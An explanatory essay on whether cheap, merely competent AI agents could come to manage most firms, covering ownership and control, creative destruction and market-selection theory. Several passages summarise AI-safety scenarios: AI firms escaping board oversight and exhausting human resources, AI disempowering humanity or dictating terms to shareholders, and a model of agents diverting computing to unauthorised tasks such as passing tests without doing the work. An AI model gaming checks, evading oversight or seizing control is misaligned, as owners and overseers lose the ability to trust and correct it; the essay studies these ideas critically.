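# Could competition put merely competent AI in charge of firms? Creative destruction and the gradual handover of management

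## What managers do and how firms are replaced

According to one economic argument, AI systems could come to manage a large share of firms without ever managing better than the best humans. They would only have to be competent, and cheap enough to run and copy that firms under their management could enter markets, grow and outlast others. The argument combines two older subjects, the division of work between a company's managers and its owners, and creative destruction, the process by which new firms, products and methods displace old ones. Through creative destruction, an economy changes partly by replacing its firms. The newer element is the AI agent, which is software built on one or more AI models that can take actions as well as produce text, such as placing an order or changing a price on a website.

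### Managers, owners and boards

A manager decides how a firm uses its labour and money. In an invented bicycle-parts wholesaler with twelve employees, the manager sets the price of a brake cable and cuts it when a rival does. The manager also picks the supplier for the spring order, decides whether to replace the driver who left, and works out whether an $80,000 packing machine would pay for itself. Occasionally, the manager has to consider whether the firm should sell directly to cyclists instead of to shops. Pricing and purchasing decisions come up every day and produce results quickly, while investment and strategy decisions are rare and can take years to prove wrong. An AI agent's success at pricing brake cables is therefore little evidence of how well it would decide whether to buy the packing machine.

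Managing a firm, owning it and sitting on its board are three different jobs. Fama and Jensen's *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the standard account, divides any business decision into four steps: initiation (proposing it), ratification (choosing among the proposals), implementation (carrying it out) and monitoring (measuring the result and handing out the rewards). The same people usually initiate and implement decisions, so Fama and Jensen group those two steps as "decision management". Ratification and monitoring make up "decision control". Bearing risk is separate from both and falls to the owner, who has a right to the money left after the firm has paid everyone it promised to pay, and who loses when nothing is left.

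At the bicycle wholesaler, one founder may do all of this. Fama and Jensen thought this sensible for small firms, because only one or two people have the knowledge needed to make the decisions, and it is hard to pass on. The founder also risks her own money, which is a safeguard against bad management. A large corporation lacks this safeguard because it has thousands of shareholders and its managers own little of it. Its shareholders rely on a board of directors, who ratify the big decisions, monitor the managers and have legal duties as directors.

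An AI manager would take over decision management, but a person could still own the wholesaler, bear its losses and veto its largest purchases. An "AI-run firm" therefore means a firm in which an AI makes the day-to-day operating decisions, whoever owns it. An AI agent has no savings to lose, so a founder who lets one manage her twelve-person company creates the same problem that Fama and Jensen identified in large firms. By their reasoning, she should keep ratifying and monitoring decisions herself, at least at first.

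How long a founder should keep the final say over an AI depends on how often each corrects errors and how often each introduces them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, describes a model by Zhong in which a decision passes along a chain, and each member may correct an error or introduce one. The member with the highest ratio of the first probability to the second should go last. Suppose the founder catches 30% of errors and spoils 5% of good decisions, a ratio of 6, while the AI catches 40% and spoils 10%, a ratio of 4. The founder should go last even though the AI catches more errors. Hadfield and Koh expected the final decision-maker to be human for now, but did not think this was inevitable. The model covers only yes-or-no choices with a known right answer, so it is more useful for checking invoices than for choosing a strategy.

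Owners hire managers because their own time is limited. Economists use the term "span of control" for how much labour and capital one manager can direct before performance falls. *Lessons from Schumpeterian Growth Theory* (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2015) reports evidence of this limit from work by Akcigit, Alp and Peters on Indian manufacturers. Larger firms were more likely to hire outside managers. Where trust was low, a firm's size depended more heavily on the size of the owner's family, since relatives could do the managing that owners did not trust outsiders to do. A shortage of management time can therefore hold back a firm's growth.

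### Five degrees of handover

Management can pass to AI a little at a time. Five degrees cover the range, and the bicycle wholesaler can illustrate each of them.

1. Advice. The founder asks a chatbot whether to raise the price of inner tubes, reads the answer and makes up her own mind.
2. Single functions. An AI agent resets all 4,000 prices every night and nobody checks them. People still do the buying, hiring and investing.
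3. Operation with human approval. An agent runs pricing, purchasing, staff rotas and customer service together, but it needs the founder's consent for any order above $5,000 and for every hire.
4. Full operation under human owners. The founder has moved abroad. She collects the profit and could replace the agent or sell the firm, but she approves nothing in advance.
5. No human owner. The founder has died and left the firm in a legal structure without any human beneficiary. The agent goes on trading, pays for its own computing out of revenue and keeps the surplus in the business.

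Firms at the last two degrees are AI-run. Operation with human approval is the borderline case, and it depends on what the person approves. The AI makes the day-to-day decisions if she signs off only a few large orders a month, but if she signs off every order, she is still the manager, with the AI assisting her.

Such graded scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. The closest recent scale, in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The founder who consents to large orders is an approver on this scale, and the founder abroad is an observer. But the scale describes one agent working on a request, whereas a firm has hundreds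 of tasks going at once. The nightly pricing agent has only an observer above it, yet the wholesaler as a whole has handed over just one function.

Job titles are a poor guide to how much of a firm's management has been handed to AI. *A brief history of the automated corporation*, a piece of speculative fiction written as if from 2041, illustrates this. In the story, companies first consult AI, then automate tasks, and then automate whole layers of management beneath a human board. Most countries still require human directors, but many of those directors let AI systems do much or all of their work. Companies with no human control even in theory remain a tiny fraction. The piece includes an explicit warning that it is not a prediction, and it is not evidence of anything, but it does show why one should classify a firm by who actually makes the decisions.

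### Competent and superhuman managers

The degree of handover measures how much an AI decides, not how well, though people often confuse the two. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make independently of an agent's capability. Developers may require a very able agent to consult its user before every step, or let a mediocre one run unattended if the task is simple and clearly defined. So the fact that a vending machine business runs without people doesn't show that its AI manages well, and an AI that only gives advice has not taken over management, however good its advice is.

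A competent AI manager runs a given kind of firm about as well as an ordinary human manager, but worse than the best. A superhuman AI manager runs it better than the best. The comparison is with people who manage that kind of firm, so an AI running a café is compared with café managers, not famous chief executives. The "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) scale, proposed earlier by Morris and colleagues, also rates AI against the range of human ability. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces that scale, on which an "expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults and a "virtuoso", such as the computer Deep Blue in chess, at least the 99th. A competent AI manager would rank far below both levels, somewhere around the middle of the people who now do the job.

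Whether an AI is superhuman or merely competent affects why it might end up managing firms. If a hundred wholesalers were ranked by the quality of their managers, a superhuman AI would improve every firm, so owners would have an obvious reason to want it. A competent AI would roughly match the manager in fiftieth place. Installing it would harm the firms near the top, make little difference in the middle and help those at the bottom. If it came to manage most of the hundred, the reason would have to be something other than the quality of its decisions, such as lower cost or ease of copying, together with a market that rewards that advantage.

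The distinction also changes what counts as an objection. A gifted human manager who outperforms every AI would refute the claim that AI is superhuman, but not the claim about competence. To weaken that claim, a critic has to show either that AI manages worse than ordinary managers or that ordinary management at a low price does not win markets.

Any judgment that an AI manages firms "about as well" as people has to count the disasters. An AI that earned the usual profit in nine firms and bankrupted the tenth would not have done as well as managers who rarely bankrupt anyone. Copying makes this worse because, as Hadfield and Koh warn, when many firms use the same agent, its mistakes may be correlated. Correlated mistakes do not average out across the economy as the mistakes of separate people tend to.

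### Creative destruction

The idea that a market economy advances by replacing its firms belongs above all to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, first published in 1942, Schumpeter (1950) complained that his colleagues studied how existing firms compete on price, with methods of production and forms of organisation held fixed. He thought the competition that mattered came from new products, technologies, sources of supply and types of organisation with a "decisive cost or quality advantage" that threatens the existence of established firms, not merely their margins. He called this process creative destruction. Because he counted new types of organisation as innovations, an AI-run firm would qualify even if it sold the same products as its competitors.

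Schumpeter's own example was a neighbourhood of small retailers who compete on service and atmosphere rather than price. More shops of the same type make little difference to the customer. Department stores, chain stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets end the old arrangement. In a footnote, Schumpeter added that the small retailer cannot adapt, however well he manages within his limits, because his new competitors can afford to sell at the price at which he buys. This is probably the nearest thing in the classic literature to the argument about AI, because good managers lost to a cheaper form of organisation that did not need a better shopkeeper in each branch.

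The chain's advantage came from buying in bulk, however, and a manager's salary is a small part of many firms' costs. We would need evidence beyond the analogy to know whether cheap management could ever open a gap as wide as the one between wholesale and retail prices.

Schumpeter argued that creative destruction comes in bursts with quieter periods between them, and that we can judge it only over decades. This is a good reason not to read too much into a few years of data on AI, but people can also use it to excuse forecasts that haven't come true yet.

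Fifty years after Schumpeter's book, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned the idea into a mathematical model, for which they shared half of the 2025 prize in economic sciences. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) explains the model with a ladder. The firm with the best technology stands at the top, where a patent lets it charge more than its costs. The patent stops rivals from copying the technology, but a rival with a better one can still climb past and take the profit. Firms invest in research because they hope to reach the top, and the more they all invest, the less time any of them stays there.

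The central formula is short. In the version that Aghion and colleagues give, a successful innovation is worth

$$V = \frac{\pi}{\rho + \lambda z}$$

where π is the yearly profit, ρ the discount rate (how much less people value next year's money than this year's), z the amount of labour in research and λ the productivity of that labour. The product λz is the rate at which innovations arrive, and so the yearly risk of losing the top place. With a profit of $1 million and a discount rate of 5%, a position that lasted for ever would be worth $20 million. Add a 15% yearly risk of displacement and the value drops to $5 million. Each innovation multiplies quality by a factor γ, which is greater than 1, and the economy grows on average at the rate λz ln γ. Faster replacement of leaders therefore goes with faster growth.

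The Nobel Prize essay points out that in the model, a newcomer who is only slightly better takes over the leader's profit, so the private reward for displacing a firm can exceed the gain to society, an effect known as business stealing. Founders might therefore have good reason to start AI-run firms that improve very little for anybody else. But the model also assumes that the winner has something better and a patent on it, which weakens the argument for AI managers. A merely competent AI manager doesn't make better decisions, so the improvement would have to be lower costs. And if any firm can rent the same AI from the same supplier, no patent stops the leader from renting it too.

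*AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) treats AI as the latest wave of creative destruction, after mechanisation, electrification, automation and digitalisation. That claim is broader than the claim that competition could put AI in charge of firms. A new technology can spread through an economy without changing who manages firms, as electricity did when factories adopted it and people continued to run them.

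### Three routes by which management changes hands

If management does pass from people to AI, it can do so by entry and exit, by adoption or by purchase.

Entry and exit is the route closest to Schumpeter's shopkeepers. Somebody founds an AI-run wholesaler, it undercuts established firms, and some of them close. No existing manager has to agree to the change. Turnover is already common. According to the Nobel Prize essay, more than a tenth of companies in the United States close every year and about as many open.

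Under adoption, the old wholesaler stays in business and hands its pricing, then its purchasing, then most of its management to an AI agent. The basic 1992 model has little room for this. Aghion and colleagues describe later versions that do, including one by Klette and Kortum in which both incumbents and newcomers innovate, and incumbents grow by taking over each other's product lines. They also report that among British firms, tougher competition pushed those near the technological frontier to innovate, since they could escape their rivals that way, but could discourage those further behind. If AI management follows that pattern, the best-run incumbents would adopt it early and the laggards would close. But it may not, since renting an AI agent takes much less skill than inventing something, and the worst-managed firms have the most to gain from an ordinary manager.

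An investor can put AI in charge of an existing firm by buying it, without starting a new firm or needing the current managers to agree. For example, the investor can buy a wholesaler and replace its managers with an AI agent while keeping its warehouse, supplier contracts and customers' trust. Economists call these complementary assets, meaning what a firm needs besides good decisions in order to profit. Buying the firm spares the investor from having to build them from nothing, as a newcomer would.

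Entry and exit shows up in counts of firms opened and closed, and purchase shows up in ownership records. Adoption may show up in neither, because the company keeps its name, its owner and perhaps even a person with the title of manager. The routes also affect each other. An owner who sees AI-run rivals opening nearby may adopt the same system out of fear, or sell while there is still a buyer. A great many firms could then change managers even if very few failed.

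## The argument that competence is enough

Several writers have each made part of this argument, most of them while debating whether humanity can keep control of AI. Together, the parts make five premises and a conclusion.

| | Step | Kind of claim | Tested under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI can manage some kinds of firm about as well as their ordinary managers do. | Empirical | Controlled experiments; Real businesses run by AI agents |
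| 2 | It costs less than a human manager, even counting its mistakes and the time people spend watching it. | Empirical | Economic models; Real businesses run by AI agents |
| 3 | Owners can run as many copies as they can buy computing for. | A fact about software, though its effect on competition is uncertain | Theory of market selection |
| 4 | Anyone may found an AI-run firm, and banks and suppliers will deal with it. | Partly legal, partly empirical | Company law; Adoption data |
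| 5 | Customers and investors go by results and do not mind who manages. | Empirical | Records of past firms; Adoption data |
| 6 | So AI-run firms multiply until they are a large share of all firms. | Inference from the rest | Theory of market selection; Records of past firms |

The safest premise is that AI managers can be copied, since anyone who has working software can run it twice. A founder who opens a second warehouse has to search for another good manager, but if her manager is an AI, she only has to pay for more computing. The podcaster Dwarkesh takes this furthest in *What fully automated firms will look like*, where he imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of its chief executive, all working from one plan. But he assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can, whereas an owner who copies an ordinary manager gets thousands of managers who are no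 better than the original. He is also only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right.

The same essay gives a reason to doubt the cost premise. If more computing leads to better decisions, firms with a lot at stake will spend heavily on it, and Dwarkesh thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on its AI chief executive. Cheap AI management is therefore most plausible where ordinary decisions are good enough, as at a bicycle-parts wholesaler, and least plausible at the top of a giant company.

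The conclusion could also be false even if all five premises are true. The premises compare an AI with a human manager, but the manager can rent the same AI as an adviser. If keeping a manager alongside the AI raises a firm's earnings by more than her salary, firms that keep their managers will do better than firms that don't.

### Byrnes's case

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?* (2026), uses the question in his title to find out why people disagree about keeping AI under human control. He goes through the usual reasons for answering no, including the claim that the best humans will always run companies better than large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Byrnes agrees with that claim but thinks it is beside the point, because other kinds of AI are possible. Human brains are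 physical systems that can found and run companies, and he sees no reason to think they are anywhere near the best possible at it. An AI could do the equivalent of 240 hours of work a day. If it needed a handshake to close a deal, it could pay someone with a camera and an earpiece to shake hands.

Other people think that AI will only ever equal humans at business. Byrnes thinks this is wrong as well, but argues that even if it were right, their conclusion would not follow, because of cost and scale. The number of competent humans is limited. Software that could run a company as skilfully as Jeff Bezos or Warren Buffett would be so profitable that people would run it on every chip in the world and then make more chips, until billions of copies were competing in every line of business. Almost all future companies would have AI founders and managers, even if no AI were better than the best people.

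This passage comes closest to the claim that competence is enough, but its examples are Bezos and Buffett, and an AI as good as either would be far better than a merely competent AI manager. The reasoning is weaker for less exceptional managers. A copy of Bezos's ability would be worth a fortune because hardly anyone has it, but plenty of people can run a parts wholesaler tolerably well, so a copy of one of them is worth roughly the salary it saves. For managers like these, the argument has to rest mostly on cost.

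Scale still helps, as Byrnes's best-known example illustrates. He offers it to people who expect founders to stay in charge and merely ask AI for advice. He concedes that many founders might do that, but says it takes only one person to wonder why she should create one great business when she could create 100,000. He imagines her company, "Everything, Inc.", running millions of AIs that look for openings and then found, staff and run separate ventures. One venture has robots building solar cells in the desert, another patents the results of its biology experiments, and a third buys land and gets permits for a gas station in Hoboken. The company spends its profits on chips to run more AIs, and its owner becomes a quadrillionaire. Byrnes calls this a caricature and says the real process could be much more gradual, with many owners.

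Now suppose the AIs are mediocre and each of the 100,000 ventures clears only $10,000 a year after paying for its AI. None of them could afford a human manager, yet together they would earn $1 billion a year. Merely competent AI could therefore fill the bottom of the market with such firms. AI-run firms might then outnumber all others while producing little of the economy's output and without putting anyone out of business.

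One reader objected that the post left out the cost of automating. A business is a bundle of tasks, and a machine that can do a task may still cost more than the wage it replaces. In computer vision, for example, much of what is technically feasible to automate is not worth automating. Byrnes replied that tasks were the wrong way to think about it. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody knew how to run a modern cloud computing business, because he and his employees had yet to invent it. An AI that could do every task Bezos had ever done would still not replace him. This is a good answer for founders of new industries but a poor one for wholesalers, whose work is mostly familiar, so the reader's cost comparison applies to them.

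Byrnes does not expect an economy full of AI-run firms, because he thinks one of two things will prevent it. A permanent worldwide ban might stop AI research before any AI could be a competent chief executive. Or, as he thinks much more likely, AIs will kill or permanently disempower humanity and then have no use for companies as we know them. If neither happened, he believes AI-run firms would fill the economy. He doesn't think legal bans on AI management would stop this, since a human frontman could sign the paperwork. He wrote the post to undermine the assumption that humans will automatically remain the protagonists of the future.

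### Present models against a management hierarchy

A commenter on the post went further and argued that a management system built from today's language models could already be highly competitive. The commenter was comparing it with a whole human hierarchy, from chief executive to team leader, rather than with any one person. A large firm needs many managers, and they have reasons to withhold information. A regional manager who has overstocked a slow-selling pedal, for instance, may keep quiet about it until after the annual review. Copies of one AI have no careers to protect, and they can read every stock report. On this view, AI management would make far worse decisions than a top human, but vastly more of them. The commenter compared it to the computer opponent in a strategy game, which plans badly but can direct every soldier on the map at every moment.

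The commenter's main evidence was that the best AI systems now forecast real-world events about as well as skilled humans. This is relevant because investment and purchasing both depend on forecasts. But a manager first has to notice that there is a question, whereas a forecasting question is already worded and has a date when the answer will be known. Removing the hierarchy's conflicting motives would also remove some of its disagreement, which is expensive but catches errors. The commenter also gave no example of a firm that works this way.

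However, the commenter thought that a very good human chief executive with AI managers underneath would stay ahead of AI management alone for a long time, and that AI would replace middle managers first and chief executives last.

If the commenter's reasoning is right, the handover should begin with existing large firms adopting AI. The shopkeeper story suggests it would begin with small firms losing to cheaper newcomers, but a twelve-person wholesaler has almost no hierarchy, so it loses little information between layers and would gain little from removing them. A large company with one human at the top and AI making nearly all the daily decisions would already count as AI-run.

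### Three accounts of firms that hold back

The commenter and Byrnes start from what AI could do for a firm that uses it, while other writers put more weight on what happens to firms that refuse.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the story of a "production web". Software companies sell a management assistant that analyses a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff, and even settle quarrels, without them. Firms that use it negotiate faster and the others fall behind, so the software spreads. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing start trading with each other and eventually need nothing from outside their network.

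Up to this point, the story requires only software that is fast and good for profits, and a competent AI manager might well be both. The rest of the story requires much more, including robots that can build almost anything and software that upgrades itself. In that part, the companies' real objectives are whatever their early training happened to produce, and boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

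Critch then retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there whoever happens to be in front. Competitive pressure to produce drives the outcome, so it matters little which firm or job goes first. The economic argument needs only the early part of the story, but the order matters little there too. Persuading one wholesaler to keep its human managers would achieve nothing if a cheaper one took its customers.

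Critics of the story asked why the firms would ever stop serving their shareholders. An automated chief executive that shared its board's aims could simply tell the board that things were going badly. They also argued that a firm should be able to set aside a small part of its output for human needs without losing much of its competitive edge. Defenders answer that check-ins slow a company down, so each board would tell its AI to carry on without them, while wishing that all the other boards would stop doing the same. This is a believable explanation of how supervision lapses, but a less convincing one of why directors who could restart the meetings would let their company use up the oxygen.

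*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also ends with humans losing control, but its argument doesn't require sudden leaps in ability or a coordinated grab for power by AIs. Firms that insist on strict human oversight are at a disadvantage. Investors favour businesses that can expand by copying software. Minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions apply to human workers but mostly not to AI. People and firms also stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace, which adds to the pressure. A wholesaler that stops training assistant managers this year will have nobody to promote in five years, and will then need AI whether or not it does the job well.

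However, "gradual" describes the pace of change, not how capable AI becomes. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investment and supply, and to compete with humans across nearly all mental work. Only the early stages of their account support the claim that mere competence is enough.

Kulveit and colleagues' reason for expecting a loss of control also goes well beyond management. They argue that economies serve people largely because they depend on people. Around 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of the economy. Without wages, most people would lose the means to influence what firms produce. In the milder version, which they call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but direct an ever smaller share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment,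 people cannot afford land, energy or food. A change of managers alone would not lead to either outcome. If AI managed every firm but people still drove the vans, nursed the sick and owned the shares, most of that 60% would still go to workers.

The fictional history of the automated corporation assumes the least. Specialised systems, rather than person-like AI executives, take over one workflow after another, and then the job of deciding which workflow to automate next. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Whole layers of management disappear over the next few years, well before robots take over the remaining manual work. Companies that are slow to automate go out of business in the mid and late 2030s because they cannot compete on price. Many people lose their jobs, but humans keep formal control, and governments are strong enough to break up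 the biggest AI-run conglomerates.

These accounts all assume that firms which hold back will lose, so their agreement on this point is weak evidence for it. If customers are slow to switch, or good human managers can match the AI-run firms' prices, the production web never forms and the slow adopters of the 2030s stay in business.

Some businesspeople take the prospect seriously, though this is evidence only of their opinion. In an article from late 2025, the consulting firm BCG asked readers to imagine an insurance company with no employees and premiums 50% below its competitors'. It acknowledged that no true AI-only firm existed yet, and expected human founders to set such a firm's mission and take legal responsibility for it. BCG, which makes money by advising incumbents, advised them to reorganise around AI themselves and suggested that they could also lend their reputations to AI-only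 newcomers that customers did not trust.

### Whether owners keep control

Losing the manager's job to AI is different from losing the firm. The owner of Everything, Inc. manages nothing and still ends up richer than anyone in history. Tom Davidson's reply to Kulveit and colleagues, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, centres on this distinction. He argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income will go to the human owners of capital. If AIs do earn wages, people can tax those wages heavily, or the wages may fall to the bare cost of running an AI because more AIs are easy to produce. He also sees no reason why competition should favour AIs that own property. An owner can tell her AI to make as much money as possible and never check on it again, and her firm will be just as quick as one without an owner.

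Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a few people, unless AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. He guesses that a future in which everybody loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He calls his notes very rough. But he seems right about competition, because the only clear advantage of an ownerless firm is that it pays no dividends and can reinvest everything, and a human owner can choose to do that too.

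Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that owners would keep their position, and compares them with the feudal aristocracy at the time of the Industrial Revolution, whose ownership of most of the old economy did not guarantee them a similar share of the new one. This is a fair warning to anyone who plans to live off shares in today's companies. But the factory owners who overtook the aristocrats were also human, so the comparison is better evidence that wealth will pass to other people than that humans will lose it altogether. Another worry is that owners would depend entirely on the state to protect their property. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but she could not if firms no longer needed human labour.

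Ownership also explains why managers may lose their jobs even if they are reluctant to replace themselves. *machine organizations* (2026), an essay about AI companies, points out that other people appoint every decision-maker and may prefer a machine. It describes two ways this could happen. In an explicit handoff, the board appoints an AI as chief executive. In an implicit one, the chief executive keeps the title and goes to the important meetings, while AI handles the correspondence and the planning. An implicit handoff is worse for owners, because they may think they are still paying for human judgment.

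*machine organizations* also predicts a struggle between owners and AI. Employees of technology companies have power because they can leave, as OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 when they sided with their chief executive, Sam Altman, against the board. Once AI does their work, that power passes to the model, which might dictate terms or even wipe out the existing shareholders. The prediction assumes that current methods of shaping an AI's goals will fail. It also applies much better to an AI company, which has built the model it relies on, than to a wholesaler. A merely competent AI manager has little power to threaten anyone, because the firm can rent one about as good from another supplier.

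Even so, an owner can replace a bad manager only if she finds out that it is bad. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that AI could ease this problem. Owners delegate to managers because nobody can write instructions for every event in advance. Where a computer can work out the best decision, owners can instruct it directly, which narrows the gap between ownership and control. Dwarkesh expects the gap to widen. Although copies of one AI would not work against each other inside the firm, they would know everything about its business, while shareholders would know roughly nothing.

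They may be talking about different decisions. The founder of the bicycle wholesaler can write a rule for brake-cable prices and compare the results with last month's sales, but she cannot write one for deciding whether to start selling directly to cyclists.

Market prices might do some of the disciplining that owners cannot. Gabor Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, works this out in a formal model. Owners give an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity and cannot enforce how it uses it. The agent puts some into useful work and diverts an amount *b* to a task that nobody authorised, such as passing performance tests without producing the software that the tests were meant to check. It values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task, and it diverts capacity up to the point where

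$$m\,\Pi_a = \frac{\psi}{b_0 + b}$$

The left side is the value of one more unit of useful work. Π<sub>a</sub> is the extra profit from that unit, and *m* is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, given the risk of an economy-wide disaster. The right side is how much the agent raises its score by diverting the unit instead. This gain shrinks as *b* grows, and the constants ψ and *b*₀ set how strong the agent's incentive to divert is.

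Some invented numbers illustrate the two forces in the model. Let ψ be 10 and *b*₀ be 1, ignore the risk of disaster, and fix the profit from a useful unit at 2. The agent diverts 4 units, because 10/(1 + 4) equals that profit. If agents everywhere divert capacity, employees have less useful AI work to build on, so firms want fewer of them and wages fall. Cheaper labour raises the profit from each remaining useful unit to, say, 2.5, and the agent cuts its diversion to 3. But in Pinter's model, diversion also makes the disaster more likely, and the disaster destroys profits without affecting the agent's score. With a 40% chance of losing half of all output, *m* falls to 0.8, the expected profit from a useful unit returns to 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, and diversion goes back up to 4.

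Because these forces oppose each other, the economy can settle into a state with little diversion or one with a lot. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates gave a single outcome with relatively little diversion. These are AI models' guesses about AI behaviour, so they do little more than make the assumptions explicit. The results on supervision are more instructive. An owner can pay to verify what her agent does, but when every firm does so, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the benefit disappears. Shifting money from extra AI capacity to verification can still leave people better off if firms do it together.

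Pinter also considers a single controller that directs the AI in many firms at once, which could result from copying. A lone agent takes wages and the risk of disaster as given, but a controller of many firms considers its effect on both. Diversion lowers the wages all its firms pay, which is a reason to divert more, but it also exposes them all to the same disaster, which is a reason to divert less. Putting more firms under one controller can therefore make the problem better or worse.

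## Theory of market selection: whether competition favours better-run firms

Market selection is the tendency of competition to let some firms survive and grow and to eliminate others, whatever their managers intended. The argument about AI managers depends on it, because one cheap AI-run wholesaler changes little unless such firms displace others. Economists have argued since 1950 about what markets select for. Most asked whether competition leaves only firms that maximise profit, but their answers also bear on AI, because a merely competent AI would have little chance if markets reliably selected the firms with the best managers.

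### Survival on realised profit

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from the fact that managers cannot foresee the results of their decisions, so telling them to "maximise profit" does not help them choose. Alchian thought economists did not need to assume that managers maximise profit. A firm that takes in more than it spends stays in business, and one that keeps making losses disappears, whether its results came from skill or luck. Alchian wrote that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits", since a firm only has to be better than its actual rivals, not perfect.

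He illustrated this with thousands of drivers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the cars on that road are still moving, and an observer might think their drivers had planned wisely. If the petrol then moves to another road, different drivers get through, although nobody has changed course. The argument depends on variety, because someone has to be on the right road to begin with. For AI-run firms to spread, some founders must try them, but they don't need good reasons.

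In another of Alchian's examples, wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he never adjusts his workforce in response. Firms that happen to use less labour will still have lower costs, and more of them will survive, so the average firm will end up using less labour. Similarly, even if no bicycle-parts wholesaler replaced its human manager with AI, the share run by AI could rise as AI-run wholesalers opened and human-run ones closed.

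But a human-run wholesaler also survives Alchian's test as long as it makes a profit, however much less its new rival spends on management. A founder who charges the same as everyone else and keeps what she saves on a manager does not drive it out of business. AI-run firms displace it only if they cut prices, or bid up rents and wages, until it makes losses.

Alchian also warned against inferring too much from survival, using an example from the mathematician Borel. Suppose two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So a firm's long life, or an AI-run shop's survival for a year, is weak evidence of good management unless one knows how many similar firms started out.

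### Friedman's stronger claim and the problem of routines

Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profit. He was answering critics who complained that real managers do not do the calculations in economics textbooks. Friedman replied that a firm would prosper and expand if it happened to act as a profit maximiser would, whether from habit, chance or anything else. Otherwise, it would lose resources and need outside money to survive. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), an introduction to a journal's special issue, points out that Alchian's claim was milder, since he expected the relatively better firms to survive, not necessarily the best possible ones.

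Even in Friedman's version, competition can favour a firm with a mediocre manager. Profit is what remains after the firm has paid for its management, so a wholesaler that earns $60,000 less than a rival because its decisions are worse, but spends $90,000 less on management, makes $30,000 more profit.

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what would have to be true for selection to leave only firms that behave like profit maximisers. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, remarked that this critique is less well known than the Friedman essay it answered. One difficulty is that selection can reward a way of doing business only if the firm sticks to it, and a firm guided by what Friedman called "random chance" may not. A wholesaler that sets good prices by luck this year will have money to expand next year, when its prices may be terrible.

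Routines supply that persistence. *An evolutionary theory of economic change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) centres on routines, a firm's regular ways of doing things, such as reordering stock or deciding whom to hire. Routines last, and are hard for other firms to copy exactly, because they consist largely of tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to write it down. Firms also search for better routines, especially when they are doing badly.

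Selection can favour a routine for long only if the routine stays profitable as more firms adopt it. Nelson and Winter saw that it might not, because the ranking of decision rules by profit can change with market conditions. An AI agent that always undercuts the bike shop next door by 5% may do well when no other shop in town uses one. Once ten shops use it, they undercut each other, and the most profitable shop may be the one whose owner knows what her customers ride. Selection also depends on firms keeping their profitable routines, but a supplier that replaces its AI model overnight may change the routines of every firm that rents it, including those whose old routines had just proved profitable.

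### Why profit maximisers may die out

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached almost the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. In their model, a firm that maximises profit, meaning the present value of the money it expects to pay out, is certain to fail eventually, while some firms with other aims have a chance of lasting for ever. Each firm has partly random earnings and keeps a reserve that grows in good years and shrinks in bad ones. It goes bankrupt if the reserve runs out.

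Each extra dollar in a firm's reserve is less useful than the one before, and above some level the owner is better off taking the money out. A profit-maximising firm therefore pays out everything above that level. Because its reserve stops growing, a run of losses will eventually exhaust it. A firm that pays out less can keep building its reserve until no likely run of losses could exhaust it.

A hypothetical wholesaler earns $120,000 in a good year and loses $80,000 in a bad one, and each year has an 80% chance of being good. It starts with $150,000. If it pays out everything above that amount, two bad years in a row will bankrupt it, and it will last 30 years on average. If it instead pays out a fixed $20,000 every year and keeps the rest, the chance that it ever fails is one in sixteen. If it pays out only what it holds above $300,000, it will last about 750 years on average. A firm that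 caps its reserve this way will eventually fail, but that matters in practice only if the reserve is small.

Dutta and Radner show that more cautious firms can still raise money from investors. When firms differ in productivity, the more productive ones can pay investors the going rate and use what is left over to build up reserves instead of maximising profit.

This result assumes that nobody can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. If somebody could, investors would put all their money into profit-maximising copies, and Friedman's argument would hold. AI managers would bring an economy closer to instant, unlimited copying than human managers ever have. But even if a founder could copy a manager in a minute, finding a warehouse would still take months, and any delay in copying is enough to restore Dutta and Radner's result.

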